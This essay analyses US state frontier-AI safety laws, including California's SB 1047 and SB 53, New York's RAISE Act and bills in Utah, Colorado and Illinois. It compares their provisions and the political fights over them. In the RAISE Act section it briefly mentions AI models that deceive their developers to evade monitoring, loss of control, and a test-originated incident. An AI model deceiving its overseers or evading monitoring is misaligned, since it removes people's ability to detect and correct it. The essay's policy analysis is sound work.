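Newsom argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

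He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

The objection about size is hard to accept as his real reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have changed his mind, but given how much SB 53 left out, it seems more likely that he cared less about which models the law covered than about what it required of their developers.

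### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure by developers, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It did not endorse a particular bill, but it gave Newsom the kind of expert basis he had said was missing. Wiener wrote much of the report into SB 53.

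Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the resulting law. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

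SB 53 mostly lets the state check whether a developer published a plan, told the truth about it and followed it, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state question whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, compulsory audits, ban on releasing a dangerous model or Board of Frontier Models.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. It got a small part of this, since a company can follow a federal rule on incident reporting and send California a copy of its report if the state finds that rule at least equivalent. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) says that SB 53 passed only after significant changes that developers had sought.

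### New York's RAISE Act, clause by clause

Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The table compares three texts, all of which cover models above 10^26 operations: the original bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the Senate and Assembly passed in June, and the replacement in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

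| Clause | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier ones | Covered | Covered above $5 million | Not covered as such |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release or use | No release or use | No ban |
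| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, but for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | None in the act |
| Power to add detailed rules | None | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

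The legislature dropped the audits and whistleblower protections before it passed the bill, although Cooley lists both among the provisions that the later amendments removed. Governor Kathy Hochul was responsible for most of the cuts after passage.

As the bill narrowed, the maximum penalty for a first violation by a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day.

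The new definition of an incident may matter more. Under the June text, a developer had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test and injured nobody. If something similar happened after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the developer could plausibly argue that it did not have to report it.

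Some changes made the law stronger. The June text covered only harms to at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage, while the new text lowers the threshold for people harmed to more than 50. It also names evading human control as a source of catastrophic risk and requires companies to tell the state about risks from internal use. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework.

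### How Hochul rewrote it

New York's governor has more control over a bill than most governors do. Legislators customarily send her a bill only when she asks for it, and MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that she can wait until the end of the year. She can also demand "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass in its next session in return for her signature. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and Hochul signed it in December, so companies had six months to lobby her. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to the bill to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

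Hochul first offered to replace the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word. According to City & State New York, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened. They also won the new office and a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle risks. They failed to keep the spending test, which would have covered well-funded startups and some Chinese developers with little revenue. The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

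Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". He and Gounardes had an incentive to present it as a win, but the claim is fair. SB 53 also gave Hochul something milder to replace their bill with. The new office can require more reporting without going back to the legislature, which may be the most valuable thing they won. That power doesn't clearly extend to making a company's framework meet a minimum standard. In May 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill that would order the office to set one (LegiList's *S 10456* (2026)).

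### Illinois and the question of auditors

Since Newsom's veto and New York's retreat, Illinois has gone further than either California or New York on audits. Its frontier AI bill, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires annual audits from 2028.

An audit law needs auditors the public can trust, and two California bills address this. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Because neither bill, in those versions, required frontier developers to have an audit, they would complement a law like Illinois's but be a poor substitute for one.

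### Washington's part in Utah and Colorado

In January 2026 the Republican Doug Fiefia introduced a Utah bill close to SB 53 in ambition. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It also included whistleblower protections and, according to KUER (2026), fines for violations. An opinion piece in the conservative press, Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), stressed that the bill created no new agency or new right to sue. Fiefia's announcement claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported it (Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). A sponsor's figure deserves some suspicion, but PYMNTS reports that the bill won unanimous support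 in committee.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called the bill "unfixable" in *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo that gave no reason beyond the administration's AI agenda. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, officials had also been urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had told him that no change would make it acceptable. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had national security concerns but didn't explain them when KUER asked.

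Fiefia had strong allies. More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They noted that his own executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. A parents' group defended the bill as "the bare minimum" in News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. During the floor debate, Fiefia cited the suicide of a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine.

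None of it was enough to pass the bill. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set it aside, and the House never held a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). People usually say Fiefia withdrew the bill, which is accurate but leaves out the pressure on him and Snider's role. The White House has no formal power over Utah's legislature, but it stopped the bill because Republican leaders in the state had reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president.

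Colorado faced a different kind of federal pressure, a Justice Department lawsuit over its 2024 AI Act. That act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier AI. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before the courts had decided whether the original could stand. The state can still strengthen the new law.

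### What success followed

The table compares the main bills. A dash means the evidence is missing or too thin to use.

| Bill | Poll support | Expert backing | Allies | Industry position | Result | Lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 59–70% in AIPI's polls, 28% in the Chamber's | Hinton and Bengio for, Li and LeCun against | Unions, film artists, Musk | Google, Meta and OpenAI against, Anthropic mildly for | Vetoed, September 2024 | The whole bill |
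| California SB 53 | — | Report by Newsom's advisers | Some of SB 1047's sponsors | Anthropic for, OpenAI wanted changes | Signed, September 2025 | SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty, release ban and board |
| New York RAISE Act | — | Hinton and Bengio for | — | Pressed for weaker terms | Signed, December 2025, then amended | Audits, whistleblower clause, release ban, most of the penalties |
| Utah HB 286 | 90%, according to its sponsor | — | Parents, Republican legislators from other states | — | No final vote, 2026 | The whole bill |
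| Colorado AI Act | — | — | Privacy group EPIC | xAI sued | Replaced, May 2026 | Many safety and testing duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | — | — | — | Signed, July 2026 | — |

SB 1047 had public support, scientists and allies behind it, but Newsom vetoed it. That support may still have been necessary. Without it, SB 1047 might have died in committee, and Newsom would have had no reason to commission a report or to sign a milder bill, SB 53. He wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the threats. The stronger bill may have made SB 53 look moderate, but SB 53 might also have passed without it.

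A bill's chances seem to depend on more than how weak it is. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law only after losing their strongest requirements, but Utah's bill was about as mild as SB 53 and never got a final vote, while Illinois passed a bill that requires audits.

The companies' consent explains the outcome best in California, where most of the leading developers opposed SB 1047 but largely accepted SB 53. Connecticut is a partial counterexample. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, in May 2026, and he signed it anyway. But a trade group's objection isn't the same as united opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and no governor has yet signed a strict frontier law over that.

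Company consent and a bill's weakness are also nearly impossible to separate, because companies consent to bills that require little of them. The party in charge matters too, since a Republican legislature has to worry about Trump's displeasure in a way that Hochul does not. Four yes-or-no explanations (assets, weakness, consent and party) can combine in 16 ways, but there are only about half a dozen bills, so most of the combinations that would distinguish the explanations have never occurred. Even a clear pattern in the table would be a poor basis for predicting the next bill's outcome.

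### The governor's desk

The governor's signature was the most important veto point in California and New York, the two states where advocates had put in the most work. California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by three to one, and the bill's opponents had lost nearly every earlier vote, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Hochul's negotiators removed it. Utah's bill, by contrast, never reached the governor.

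The industry's advantages are greatest when a bill reaches the governor. Advocates can spread calls and meetings across California's 120 legislators, most of whom will hear from few paid lobbyists on any one bill, but a governor hears from everyone. Companies can afford the handful of lobbyists who know him personally, and they can warn him that they will invest elsewhere. He is also held responsible for the whole state's economy, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

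The lesson for advocates is to find out early what a governor would sign, and to recruit allies whose views he values before the bill reaches him. They should probably treat his stated objections with caution, since satisfying Newsom's complaint about model size would not have saved SB 1047. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If California's legislature tries again to require frontier audits, his successor's view of them will matter more than another ten points of public support.
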